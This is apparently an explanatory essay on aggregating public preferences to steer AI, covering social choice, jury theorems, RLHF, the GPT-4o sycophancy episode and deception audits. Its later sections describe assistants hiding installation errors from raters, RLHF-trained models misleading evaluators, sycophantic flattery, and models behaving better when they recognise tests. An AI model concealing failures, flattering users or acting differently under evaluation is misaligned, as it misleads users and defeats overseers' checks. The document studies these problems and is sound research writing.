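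Gârbacea (2026) concedes in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* that Arrow's conditions do not apply directly to reward models, because reward models work with scores. But Gârbacea argues convincingly that the main lesson still applies, since every method of combining conflicting preferences favors some people over others. Altman's "weighted average or whatever" leaves the choice of method open. Gârbacea would mostly avoid that choice by fitting each model to its user, within safety limits that apply to everybody. People would still have to agree on those limits, including the virology rule.

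Randomizing is another way to treat the three groups equally. In *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) describe methods that spread a model's behavior across the options in a cycle. Here, the model would follow each rule a third of the time. That might be acceptable for a disagreement about tone, but it would be useless for virology, because a stranger who met a refusal could ask again.

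### How a reward model settles disagreements

RLHF has its own way of settling disagreements, though its developers did not present it as a voting rule. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, worked out what that rule is. They considered training data with "hidden context", meaning anything that influenced a rater's choice but that the reward model never sees, such as the rater's income or religion. Given unlimited comparisons and a reward model flexible enough to give any answer any score, they proved that standard training ranks answers by their Borda count, named after another eighteenth-century Frenchman:

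Borda count of an answer = the average share of raters who prefer it to each of the other answers

Suppose that 60 of 100 raters like a frank answer to a medical question best, a cautious answer second and a refusal least. The other 40 like the cautious answer best, then the refusal, then the frank answer. The frank answer beats each of the others by 60 to 40, so its count is 0.60. The cautious answer gets 40 percent against the frank one and 100 percent against the refusal, so its count is 0.70, and it wins. Training with the reward model would therefore make the chatbot cautious, although a majority prefers the frank answer to both alternatives. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists this outcome among the known failures of Borda-like rules. The cautious answer may also be a decent compromise, since no one in the example puts it last.

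A more serious problem is that the result depends on which answers the developers included. Without the refusal, which nobody ranked first, the frank answer would have won by 60 to 40. It would also have won if the comparisons had included four versions of it that raters liked equally. Each version would have scored 0.54 and the cautious answer 0.52, without anyone changing their mind. Halpern and colleagues explain that this is a risk with chatbots because a model asked for several candidate answers tends to produce paraphrases. Researchers have a correction that gives less weight to near-duplicates, but someone has to decide how similar two answers must be to count as duplicates.

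Raters can also gain by lying. If the 60 who like frankness claimed to prefer the refusal to the cautious answer, the cautious answer's count would fall to 0.40 and the frank answer would win. Paid raters have little reason to lie, but if the answers of a billion people set the rules for everyone, political parties, companies and governments would have plenty of reason to organize it, and they could tell their supporters which answers to give.

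Siththaranjan and colleagues also tested how hidden context affects safety. They used a public dataset in which raters had picked the more helpful answer in half of the comparisons and the less harmful answer in the other half. They trained a reward model on both halves and tested it on jailbreaks, which are prompts written to trick a model into giving a harmful answer. The reward model preferred the harmful answer to a safe one in 25 percent of cases. The researchers then built a version that estimated a range of scores for each answer, and they used the bottom of the range to judge the answer. This version preferred the harmful answer in 13 percent of cases, and was almost as good as the first model at recognizing helpful answers to ordinary questions.

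Disagreement among raters is therefore a useful warning, which developers lose if they average the scores. But the raters disagreed only because some of them recognized that harmful answers were harmful. If no rater can tell that a paragraph on laboratory technique is dangerous, their scores for it will fall within a narrow range.

### Small gains, large losses and shared words

A comparison records which option someone prefers, but not how much it matters to them. Suppose a more permissive rule would benefit 95 of every 100 people by one unit each, perhaps by saving them some time, and would cost the other five 100 units each. The average effect per person is

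(95 × 1 − 5 × 100) / 100 = −4.05

Yet 95 percent of people would vote for the rule, and a reward model trained on their votes would score it almost three points above the stricter one. If the five had lost only one unit each, the average effect would have been +0.90, and no vote would have changed. Asking a billion people instead of 100 would confirm that 95 percent are in favor, but it would not show how much the other 5 percent lose.

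Siththaranjan and colleagues describe a more realistic case, in which a chatbot advises high school students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students. Their feedback trains the chatbot to mention the grant less, which makes it slightly better for them and much worse for the students who need the money. The researchers proved that no method can always recover the average benefit from comparisons alone, even with an unlimited number of them.

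Surveys could ask people how strongly they feel, but that would give them a reason to exaggerate. It is also hard to know whether one person's 100 units equal another's. Arrow thought that adding up different people's utilities made no sense. That seems too strict when one person would lose their life and another a few minutes, but comparing two people's moral objections is much harder. Siththaranjan and colleagues add that catering to whoever has the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. An easier improvement is to ask each rater for more comparisons. According to Halpern and colleagues, under certain assumptions, two comparisons per person instead of one are enough to work out what types of voters there are and how common each type is. A second question to the same people can therefore help more with this task than any number of new respondents.

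People can also mean different things by the same words. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) analyzed short written instructions for an AI model from 1,500 people in 75 countries. Truthfulness was the most common request, made by 49 percent, while no other value reached 25 percent. Most of those who requested it just asked for facts or accuracy. Among those who explained what they meant, some wanted the consensus of experts, some wanted every side of an issue so that they could decide for themselves, and some wanted views that are unpopular or politically incorrect. A model answering a question about vaccine safety could not fully satisfy all of them.

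People disagreed more openly about safeguards. About 11 percent of respondents mentioned them, and of these 65 percent wanted them, 23 percent rejected them and the rest had mixed feelings. These percentages are approximate, because two researchers who independently coded a sample of the answers agreed only moderately. There is less reason to doubt that people meant different things by the same word. A company could interview a billion people and find that half of them want a truthful AI without learning which meaning of "truthful" to train for.

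Choosing respondents more carefully may help more than adding more of them. In *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, Sana, Wu and Wells (2026) used sortition, the random selection within quotas that organizers use for citizens' assemblies. They drew a panel of 145 from a pool of 1,394 raters, roughly matching US adults on seven characteristics, including age, religion and education. They trained one model on the panel's choices and another on everyone's. An AI judge then compared the models' answers against the public constitution from the experiment by Huang and colleagues. The panel's model won 61.8 percent of the comparisons, although it had learned from about a tenth as many choices.

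Better representation may not fully explain this result. The researchers also trained a model on the full pool, giving more weight to people whom the lottery was more likely to pick. On average, this should teach the same values as training on a panel chosen by the lottery, yet the weighted model won only 52 percent of comparisons against the unweighted one. The researchers trained on only one panel, so it may have been an unusually good one. Although the panel matched the demographics of the United States, only 56 of its 145 members lived there. Even a perfectly representative panel would need a rule for combining its members' answers.

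### When a majority is likely to be right

Questions of fact offer more hope, because errors can cancel out. Condorcet also proved the best-known theorem on this subject. Suppose a question has two possible answers, one of them correct. Each voter is more likely than not to be right, all are equally likely to be right, and their errors are independent. According to his jury theorem, adding voters then makes the majority more reliable, and its chance of being right approaches certainty. If each voter is right 60 percent of the time, a majority of 11 is right about 75 percent of the time, a majority of 101 about 98 percent, and a majority of 1,001 almost always. (Estimating how likely a catastrophe is takes an average or a median instead of a vote, which raises further problems.)

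The theorem also implies that when each voter is right less than half the time, adding voters makes the majority less accurate. If each voter is right only 40 percent of the time, the majority vote of 101 people is right about 2 percent of the time. People can easily fall below 50 percent on a technical question where the obvious answer is wrong, such as whether a harmless-looking paragraph of biology is safe.

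A majority's accuracy also depends on how knowledge is distributed within the group. *More, better or different?* (2024), a paper on the size and competence of juries, gives an example with three jurors who are right 70 percent of the time on average. Their majority is right about 78 percent of the time if all three are equally good, but it is always right if two of them are always right and the third is right only 10 percent of the time. *On the probability of the Condorcet Jury Theorem*, a 2021 paper, argues that the theorem is very unlikely to hold for an arbitrary collection of voters unless the more competent ones get more weight. For independent voters, the ideal weight is the logarithm of the odds of being right, so a specialist who is right 90 percent of the time should count for about five people who are right 60 percent of the time. With these weights, a large enough public would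 still outvote the specialists, and should, if its errors were independent.

They rarely are. People read the same news, share the same assumptions and increasingly consult the same chatbots. A standard formula shows how much this matters. If the errors of any two respondents have a correlation of r, the average of n answers is only as precise as the average of this many independent ones:

n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

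If the correlation between people's errors, r, is 0.1, then 100 people are equivalent to about nine independent people, 1,000 to 9.9, and a billion to ten. The equivalent number can never exceed 1/r, however many people take part. Reducing the correlation to 0.01 would raise the limit to 100, so finding people who make different mistakes helps far more than finding more people.

The formula measures the precision of an average but does not fully determine how often a majority is right. *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (2026) describes earlier work showing that groups with the same correlation can differ greatly in accuracy. A model in which some voters copy an opinion leader shows why. Karge (2026), in *Bridging Dependence*, translates the influence of such a leader into standard measures of correlation. Suppose the leader is a popular chatbot that is right 60 percent of the time,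 as are people who think for themselves. If each person has a 32 percent chance of copying the chatbot, the correlation between any two people is about 0.1. When the chatbot is wrong, only about 41 percent of people get the answer right, so the majority of a billion people is right only when the chatbot is, which is 60 percent of the time. If each person has only a 10 percent chance of copying it, 54 percent still get the answer right when it is wrong, and the majority of a very large group is almost always right.

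### When everyone has the same evidence

People who never influence one another can still be wrong together if they all rely on the same evidence. *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* (Dietrich and List, 2004) changes Condorcet's model to allow for this. Instead of treating each vote as a separate clue to the truth, it assumes that the truth affects the evidence, which then affects the votes. Each juror is more likely than not to interpret the evidence as an ideal observer would, but even an ideal observer will be wrong if the evidence is misleading, as when the wind blows an innocent person's hair to a crime scene.

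"A Model of Jury Decisions Where All Jurors Have the Same Evidence" proves that as a jury grows, its chance of reaching the right verdict approaches the chance that the evidence is not misleading. Suppose a safety test gives the right result 90 percent of the time, and each person reading the report interprets it correctly 60 percent of the time. A single reader is right 58 percent of the time, and a majority of 101 readers is right about 88 percent of the time. A majority of a billion is right only 90 percent of the time, because adding readers corrects misreadings of the report but not errors in the test result.

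This can leave considerable doubt even when everyone agrees. If one model in ten is dangerous and a particular model passes the test, there is still about a 1.2 percent chance that it is dangerous. A unanimous vote by a billion readers cannot reduce that figure. If the model also passed a second, equally accurate test with independent errors, the chance would fall to about 0.14 percent. Dietrich and List make the same point about courts, where even a unanimous jury of ten million cannot establish guilt beyond reasonable doubt if the evidence is not strong enough.

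The theorem applies to experts too, and Dietrich and List mention expert panels specifically. Twenty virologists who read one company's report face the same limit on accuracy as the public, though they will get close to it with fewer people. Their advantage is that they can run another test. Raters who see only a model's final answer, and not what it did to produce it, are like a jury that cannot ask for more evidence.

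*Jury Theorems* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2021), by Dietrich and Spiekermann, concludes that larger groups do tend to be more reliable, but that the infallibility of huge groups is an artifact of unjustified assumptions. Condorcet assumed that votes are independent and that each voter is likely to be right, and these conditions are hard to satisfy together. Votes are independent only once we account for everything that influences them all, including misleading evidence, and when the evidence is misleading, most voters are no longer likely to be right. A company that asks a million people to interpret a test result will probably do better than one that asks ten of the same people, but it can't expect to do much better than one that asks 1,000.

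### What crowds know that specialists do not

In *Democratic Reason* (2012), the political theorist Hélène Landemore argues that democracy is justified partly because it tends to produce better decisions than rule by a few, however clever they are. A society cannot know in advance which problems it will face, so it cannot know whose way of thinking it will need. She argues that including everyone is the safest way to include those people. Discussion then lets people improve one another's ideas, and majority voting helps cancel out the remaining errors.

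Her argument draws on a theorem that Lu Hong and Scott Page published in 2004. They imagined problem solvers searching for the highest point in a landscape, each with a different method. When one gets stuck, another takes over. Nobody can always find the highest point alone, but wherever the search stops short of it, somebody in the population can climb higher. Under these and a few other conditions, a group picked at random from a large pool can beat a group made up of the best individual performers. The best performers tend to use similar methods and get stuck in the same places, while a random group is more likely to include someone who can continue the climb.

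The mathematician Abigail Thompson argued in 2014 that the theorem is close to trivial, because it assumes that the best performers are nearly copies of one another and that someone outside their group can always improve on their answer. Those assumptions almost guarantee that the best performers lose. Patrick Grim and colleagues found in 2019 that the result also depends on the landscape. Hong and Page's simulations used a random one, where doing well in one place does little to predict doing well in the next. On smoother landscapes, where skill carries over from one problem to a similar one, groups of the best performers often won. Virology seems closer to a smooth landscape, since someone who has grown one virus has learned a lot about growing another.

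The theorem also assumes that everyone can recognize a better answer once somebody finds it. People often can when the answer is a better-worded rule or a fairer compromise, but most would have to take on trust a claim that a certain protocol would fail in practice. But experts can be too similar as well. A chemist, a nurse and a former smuggler might each think of something that a company's testers had missed if those testers all trained in the same few laboratories. Landemore's argument is a good reason to have a wider group of people look for dangers, even if it does not show that everyone should vote on what they find.

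People with varied local knowledge can beat specialists when they have seen different things, can tell when something is wrong, and can report it to someone who will check. A pharmacist may notice that a chatbot gives the wrong dose for a medicine sold only in her country, and a Yoruba speaker may find that it ignores a safeguard when answering in Yoruba. One confirmed report is enough to establish a problem, even if a million other people noticed nothing, so counting opinions is the wrong way to combine this kind of knowledge.

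Adding more conversations makes rare failures much more likely to appear. If a failure occurs in one of every 100,000 conversations, a team that tests 1,000 conversations has about a 1 percent chance of seeing it. Among a million conversations with ordinary users, it will almost certainly occur at least once, and probably about ten times. But if only one in 100 users who encounter the failure recognizes and reports it, the company has only about a 10 percent chance of hearing about it from them. Users also find failures only after the company has released the model, which is tolerable for a fault that is easy to correct. The user most likely to recognize a dangerous answer about virology may be the one who was looking for it, and that person has no reason to report it.

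## Deception and flattery: failures that users may approve of

Public input works best on faults that people can see. But chatbots now run programs, search the web and edit files, and users often see only a short report of that work. If the report makes a failure look like a success, users will sincerely approve of the work. Deception here means behavior that leads people to believe something false about what a model did, knows or aims to do. A model can deceive people without planning to, because its training may have favored whatever looked good.

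### What raters see and what they infer

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyzes what RLHF does when raters see only part of a model's work. In its main example, an AI assistant installs software on a user's computer, and the rater reads only a log of the computer's output. The assistant can keep error messages out of the log. When the log has no message about a program, the rater has to guess what happened, and the rating depends on that guess.

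Suppose a working installation is worth 10 and a failed one 0. Some programs print a confirmation when they install correctly and others print nothing, and the raters don't know which kind this is. They think a blank log means success 60 percent of the time, so they value it at

0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

This program always prints a confirmation, so a blank log means the installation failed and the assistant hid the error. Raters give an admitted failure 0 and a concealed failure 6, although the user doesn't have the software either way.

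More raters would only measure the 6 more precisely. They couldn't detect the 0, because none of them would see the failed installation. A jury whose members all have the same misleading evidence is in a similar position.

Suppose an assistant can use either a careful method that succeeds 70 percent of the time and reports its errors, or a hasty one that succeeds 50 percent of the time and hides them. If a success is worth 10 and a failure 0, the careful method is worth 7 on average and the hasty one 5. Raters also give the careful method an average of 7, but they give the hasty one 10 when it succeeds and 6 when it fails, for an average of 8. Training on their ratings would therefore teach the assistant to work hastily and hide its errors.

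Lang and colleagues proved a general version of this. They call the amount by which raters overvalue a piece of work its overestimation error, and the amount by which they undervalue it its underestimation error. Averaged over everything a model does,

how good it looks = how good it is + average overestimate − average underestimate

For the hasty method, the equation is 8 = 5 + 3 − 0. With unlimited comparisons, RLHF selects the behavior that looks best to raters. If another behavior is actually better, the equation implies that raters overestimate the selected behavior more than the better one, underestimate it less, or both.

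Lang and colleagues call the two possibilities deceptive inflation and overjustification. A model shows deceptive inflation if raters overestimate it more than they overestimate the truly best model, and it looks better to them than the best model does. It shows overjustification if raters underestimate it less than the best model but it is actually worse, which happens when raters are too suspicious. Suppose another program prints nothing when it installs correctly. The installation is worth 10, but raters again value the blank log at 6. The assistant could instead print a long log that proves the installation worked. Users dislike the clutter, so this installation is worth 9, and raters value it at 9. Training would choose the long log, and users would get slightly worse service because the assistant had to impress the raters.

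The proof assumes that what happened fully determines what the raters see. The wider model also assumes that raters share one set of values, hold consistent beliefs, and make choices that follow the usual RLHF formula. Lang and colleagues consider this optimistic, since real raters are less rational. Their model also leaves out the possibility that the AI talks to the rater about its own work. Chatbots do this routinely, so the real problem is probably worse.

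The problem disappears if raters see everything that matters. It also disappears if they know exactly how the assistant behaves and reason perfectly, because they would then value this program's blank log at 0. Less informed raters would be enough in the example, where training would favor the careful method as long as they thought a blank log meant success less than 40 percent of the time.

Another remedy is to give the learning system a description of what raters believe when they see each log, so that it can correct for their guesses. Lang and colleagues tried this in four small simulations in which ordinary RLHF had failed to find the best behavior. It worked in three, though they attribute one of those successes to luck. In the fourth, different sets of values would have led raters to make the same choices, so no learning method could have identified the raters' values from their choices.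 In practice, a developer would also have to know what raters believe, which varies from person to person.

Checking some of the computers is simpler. If 60 percent of blank logs really meant success, the chance that ten chosen at random would all be failures is about one in 10,000. A technician who checks ten computers and finds only failures can therefore reject the 60 percent figure, which a billion people could not do by reading the logs.

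### Raters who accept wrong answers

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether RLHF has this effect on real people. They used two small models, both far weaker than today's. One read a passage, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. The other wrote short programs. Thirty-five experienced readers, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes to judge each answer. Ten engineering and computer science students who knew the programming language had ten minutes to judge each program. Both groups earned more for correct judgments. For each task, they judged responses to 250 questions from the model before and after RLHF, without knowing which version had produced them.

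For the reading task, the researchers tried a reward model trained on people's judgments of similar arguments and another trained on general chatbot preferences. For the programs, they rewarded passing the two simplest tests, because the students mostly checked programs with a few simple tests of their own. The last two columns cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after RLHF:

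| Task | Wrong judgments before RLHF | After | Wrong answers accepted before RLHF | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, specific reward model | 42.9% | 58.5% | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | 40.8% | 48.2% | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | 31.3% | 45.7% | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Evaluators approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of the models' work after RLHF, although the work was hardly more accurate. In one case, their judgments were less accurate than chance. They used the full three minutes for reading and spent slightly longer on the programs than before, so a lack of effort doesn't explain their mistakes. The trained models had become more convincing. Their arguments for wrong answers were more consistent and cited more plausible evidence, some of it invented, and their faulty programs were harder to read.

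These figures would be alarming for a mass survey. If evaluators were equally likely to accept any wrong answer and erred independently, a majority of 101 evaluators would have accepted a wrong answer about 3 percent of the time before training with the specific reward model and about 99.9 percent of the time afterwards.

But the experiment had serious flaws. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, examined its code and found that the reward models never saw the passage. The model being trained saw only the beginning, which was too little to answer the question in more than 85 percent of cases. It therefore had little chance to learn to answer correctly and learned to be persuasive instead. Chandna and colleagues then repeated the version with the general reward model, using a newer language model that reasoned before answering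 and showing both models the whole passage. RLHF now raised the language model's accuracy from 49 to 72 percent, and they found no sign that it had learned to mislead.

The replication by Chandna and colleagues is also limited, because it repeated one of the three setups and did not use human evaluators. When the researchers restored the shortened passages but kept their other changes, the newer model still did not learn to mislead, though it learned little else. Wen and colleagues replied that they had withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate people who have no time to check a long document.

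The 2024 error rates are therefore a poor guide to what RLHF does in general, but together the two experiments fit the theory fairly well. Accuracy improved only in the experiment where the feedback could depend on the truth. In the other, the model just became more persuasive. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) also found that approval and misleading language rose together. RLHF increased the share of answers that received the top rating by 48 percent, to more than 80 percent. In a marketplace scenario, the trained model also used more empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and paltering (misleading people with true statements).

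### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, on 24 April 2025, about two weeks after Altman told the TED audience how much he cared about what users want. It withdrew the update four days later because of sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter or agree with users at the expense of accuracy or their interests. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

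The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including better use of memory, fresher data, and a new reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. A thumbs-down is useful because it usually means something went wrong, but people also tend to give a thumbs-up to answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.

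OpenAI tested the update before releasing it. The update did well on automated tests of behavior. OpenAI also ran A/B tests, giving a small share of users the new version and comparing their ratings and habits with everyone else's. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, reports that of the many candidate versions engineers had prepared, one they called HH stood out because users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back every day.

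OpenAI's experienced model designers spend time talking to each new version before release, and some of them said that this one felt slightly off. The company had to decide whether to hold back a popular update because of a few people's impressions. It released the update and later called that decision "the wrong call".

Accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI says its hands-on testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy and that some were more worried about tone and style. But employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had found HH too eager to validate users and had set up a chat channel to discuss sycophancy. If the employees are right, the specialists had identified the problem and the company gave more weight to users' ratings.

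The specialists had also failed. OpenAI's Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy, but the company did not require models to pass a test for it before release. Anthropic had developed a sycophancy test in 2022. Such a test would have given OpenAI's doubters a measurement to weigh against the A/B results. OpenAI's safety tests focused on malicious users, and its checks for deception mostly tracked progress and did not block releases.

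Users exposed the fault within days. They complained that ChatGPT was calling them geniuses, and it told a user who mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe" that the idea had potential. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had accepted that something was wrong. It changed the model's instructions that night and began restoring an earlier version on Monday.

One likely reason users approved of the model in the test but condemned it after release is that the test mostly added up reactions to separate answers. A single compliment is pleasant, and the flattery becomes obvious only after several, or when you see the model praise a terrible idea. The complaints also came from the most vocal users, so a silent majority may have still liked the update, and a poll might well have supported keeping it. The complaints were valuable because OpenAI could confirm them, however many people agreed.

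Some users have become good at detecting flattery. Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026), in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, studied 3,600 Reddit posts and about 140,000 comments from the second half of 2025. Users described testing ChatGPT by giving it deliberately weak business ideas, asking the same question in different ways, and comparing its answers with those of other chatbots. Users learn more from such tests than from another ordinary conversation. But Noshin and colleagues also found that people dealing with trauma, mental illness or isolation often sought affirming answers because they found them supportive.

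The restored version, from late March, was also sycophantic, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, and Altman said the same of "the last couple of" updates. An early warning had come in March, when he and other executives received emails from people who described incredible conversations with ChatGPT and felt that it understood them as no person ever had. These users would presumably have given it the highest rating in a satisfaction survey. The Times found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises while talking to ChatGPT, including nine who were hospitalized and three who died. A list of cases can't show how many of these crises ChatGPT caused or how many others it helped people avoid.

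OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy, invite volunteers to try some updates early, and block a release over bad behavior even when A/B tests looked good. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it said it had relied too much on short-term feedback and was exploring "broader, democratic feedback" on ChatGPT's default behavior. Unlike a thumbs-up, which records only whether somebody liked an answer, a good interview covers what they want from an AI in general, and many people would probably say that they don't want flattery.

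### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which was less validating and pushed back against delusional thinking. Many users were furious. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quoted a Reddit post with 10,000 upvotes from a user who said GPT-4o had helped them through anxiety, depression and some of the darkest periods of their life. Altman soon replied on Reddit, "ok, we hear you all on 4o" (Willison, 2025), and OpenAI restored the model for paying customers.

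Complaints led OpenAI to withdraw a flattering version of GPT-4o in April and bring GPT-4o back in August. The two sets of complaints probably came from different people, and their demands were compatible, since someone can dislike absurd praise and still want a warm chatbot. But a company that just followed its loudest users would have had trouble keeping a consistent policy.

The campaign, known as Keep4o, was about more than flattery. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) analyzed 1,482 posts from nine days in August. Free Press Journal reports that Huiqian Lai of Syracuse University found that more than 33 percent of nearly 1,500 such posts described the chatbot as more than a tool, and 22 percent as a companion. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) classified roughly 57,000 posts and found that nearly 10 percent dealt with users' rights and the governance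 of AI. Some participants were evidently asking for a say in decisions about products they rely on, which is close to what Altman had proposed to give them.

OpenAI (2026) announced in January that it would retire GPT-4o on 13 February, and said that only 0.1 percent of users still chose it each day. That share may represent several hundred thousand people, and it probably understates demand because free users could not choose the model. More than 21,000 people signed a petition to save GPT-4o, according to *OpenAI Just Killed the ChatGPT Model* (Small, 2026), while the company faced several wrongful-death lawsuits that mentioned it.

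The people who wanted GPT-4o back knew how much the model meant to them, which OpenAI's tests could not measure. A safety team should take that attachment seriously as a drawback of removing the model. But these users could not know how the model was affecting everyone else. After GPT-5 came out, OpenAI's safety staff analyzed a sample of conversations and estimated that 0.07 percent of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. That would be about 560,000 people, though ChatGPT may not have caused their symptoms. Users could not have made this estimate from their own conversations alone.

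The company also had a commercial reason to listen. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the head of ChatGPT told employees in October 2025 that the safer model was not connecting with users. A memo linked to his message set a goal of increasing daily users 5 percent by the end of the year.

### What people choose when flattery is available

Experiments can separate the effects of flattery from those of other changes in a model update. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) first gave 11 language models 2,000 Reddit posts about personal conflicts in which other Reddit users had judged the poster to be in the wrong. On average, the models affirmed the poster's actions in 51 percent of cases.

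Cheng and colleagues then ran two randomized experiments with 1,604 people. In one, participants read a story about a conflict and either a flattering or a more critical AI reply. In the other, they discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a flattering or non-flattering chatbot. Participants who got flattering replies rated them about 9 percent higher in both experiments. They also trusted the AI more and were more willing to use it again.

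Flattery also affected how people judged themselves. In the live conversations, those who talked to the flattering chatbot rated themselves as 25 percent more in the right and were 10 percent less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger for the invented stories (62 and 28 percent). The researchers measured people's intentions right afterwards and did not check whether anyone apologized. The other person in each conflict also had an interest in the quality of the advice, but nobody asked them to rate it.

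In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), 500 Americans talked briefly about a personal problem with three unlabeled chatbots, one that affirmed their views, one that was neutral, and one that challenged them. Afterwards, 54.6 percent said they would most like to keep talking to the sycophantic chatbot, compared with the 33 percent expected by chance. Those who chose it said it understood them best and was easy to talk to, but they were no more likely than the other participants to say that it gave the most useful advice.

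A simple majority vote on a default would therefore have selected the sycophantic chatbot, although 45.4 percent of people preferred one of the others. Letting people choose their own chatbot would satisfy more of them, but it would not protect them from effects they cannot notice. The same researchers found such effects in a three-week experiment with 1,364 people. Those assigned to the sycophantic chatbot became nearly as inclined to seek advice from it as from friends and family. They rated their satisfaction with their real social lives at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group.

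That difference is small, and the two groups spent about the same amount of time with other people. Still, it shows what an experiment can add to an interview, because nobody can tell from their own experience that they would have been 0.19 points more satisfied with a different chatbot. Ibrahim and colleagues could detect the difference only because they randomly assigned people to chatbots and compared the groups.

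In November 2026, Naveed and Fain compared accuracy with approval directly in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*. They tested four versions of one model. The objective version was instructed to put accuracy first, the baseline had no special instructions, and the other two were instructed to be mildly or strongly sycophantic. In an automated test, a simulated user repeatedly pressed each version to accept a false answer. The objective version finished with the right answer 81.9 percent of the time, the baseline 59.6 percent, the mildly sycophantic version 44.7 percent and the strongly sycophantic one 8.7 percent.

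Two hundred people then discussed three policy questions, such as whether a four-day workweek should become standard, with one of the four versions. The objective version received the lowest ratings for respect and satisfaction, averaging 3.66 out of 5 for respect, compared with 4.47 for the strongly sycophantic version. Ratings of the baseline and the two sycophantic versions did not differ significantly. From these ratings alone, a company could not have distinguished the model that held on to the truth 59.6 percent of the time from the one that did so 8.7 percent of the time.

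Naveed and Fain point out that they measured accuracy and approval in different tasks, so participants did not knowingly prefer a less accurate answer. People may also have disliked the objective version's tone more than its disagreement. If so, a developer could reduce the conflict between accuracy and approval by making an accurate model more pleasant. In a separate experiment on writing emails, people who received the objective version's feedback did not write significantly better or worse final drafts than the others. The objective version's accuracy may matter more when people depend on the AI for facts.

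People can sincerely want an honest chatbot and still enjoy being told that they are right, so these preferences are compatible with Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale's finding that truthfulness is what people most often request from AI. This is a reason to favor Altman's long interviews over thumbs-up buttons. But a developer who learns from interviews that people want honesty still has to check whether the model is honest, and users' ratings are a poor way to do so.

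### What specialists can find, and what they miss

Specialists can look for deception without relying on a model's own account of its work. One method is the hidden-objective audit, in which one team trains a model to pursue a secret goal and other teams try to discover it. Because the organizers know the goal, they can measure how well the auditors' methods work.

In one such exercise in 2025, Anthropic trained a model to do whatever it believed reward models overrate, then had four teams investigate it. The three teams that could examine the model's internal workings and training data found the objective, but the fourth, which could only talk to the model, did not. ChatGPT's users are in much the same position as the fourth team, though there are far more of them and they are not looking for a hidden goal.

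Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it produces an answer, can also help. To build a probe, one of the field's simpler tools, researchers record a model's internal activity while it reads contrasting statements, such as an assistant affirming and denying that it is helpful. The difference in activity gives them a pattern to look for when the model is working. Earlier researchers tried a probe on a model they had trained to write flawed programs whenever a certain trigger appeared. Given one flawed and one sound program picked at random, the probe ranked them correctly 99.3 percent of the time.

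When Wen and colleagues tried an improved version of the probe on their own programming model, it did little better than guessing. The model had learned to write programs that passed simple tests, but nobody had trained it to write flawed ones on purpose. It may have had no internal sign that a program was wrong, leaving the probe nothing to detect. Their training setup had its own flaws, and newer tools may do better. Still, the result is a good reason not to assume that a method that detects deliberately trained deception will also detect deception that arises by accident.

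Audits have the same weakness. An auditor who finds three of four planted goals has shown a success rate only for planted goals, and perhaps only for goals like those the organizers thought of. If the auditor then examines a new model and finds nothing, the model may have no hidden objective, or it may have one that the methods miss.

Models that recognize tests make the results even harder to interpret. OpenAI and Apollo Research found in 2025 that models were less likely to act covertly when they showed signs of recognizing a test. Suppose a model misbehaves in 5 percent of ordinary conversations but never in a test that it recognizes. If it recognizes four out of five tests, testers will see it misbehave only 1 percent of the time. A million more tests of the same kind would measure that 1 percent more precisely but would not reveal the true rate of 5 percent, just as more raters could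 not reveal the concealed failure in the software example.

Testers can reduce this problem by making tests more realistic, looking inside the model for signs that it has recognized a test, and examining samples of real conversations with users' permission. Real conversations are especially useful because they contain no test for the model to recognize. None of these methods is reliable enough to be conclusive, and in October 2026 METR was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk of misalignment.

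## Dangerous capabilities: how experts test whether a model has crossed a threshold

What people want from a model is almost no evidence of what it can do. Suppose testers think there is a 20 percent chance that a new model could guide a beginner through producing a dangerous virus. The company then asks a billion people how the model should treat questions about virology. The usual rule for learning from evidence shows how far their answers should move the testers' estimate:

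odds after the survey = odds before it × (chance of these answers if the model has the ability ÷ chance of these answers if it lacks it)

People would answer the same way whether or not the model had the ability, because most of them have never used the model and would not recognize the ability if they saw it. The fraction is therefore 1, and the estimate stays at 20 percent. A survey could also ask what the model has already done for people, which would be more informative. But those answers are observations, and testers can make better ones by giving the model the dangerous task themselves.

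### From a route to harm to a decision

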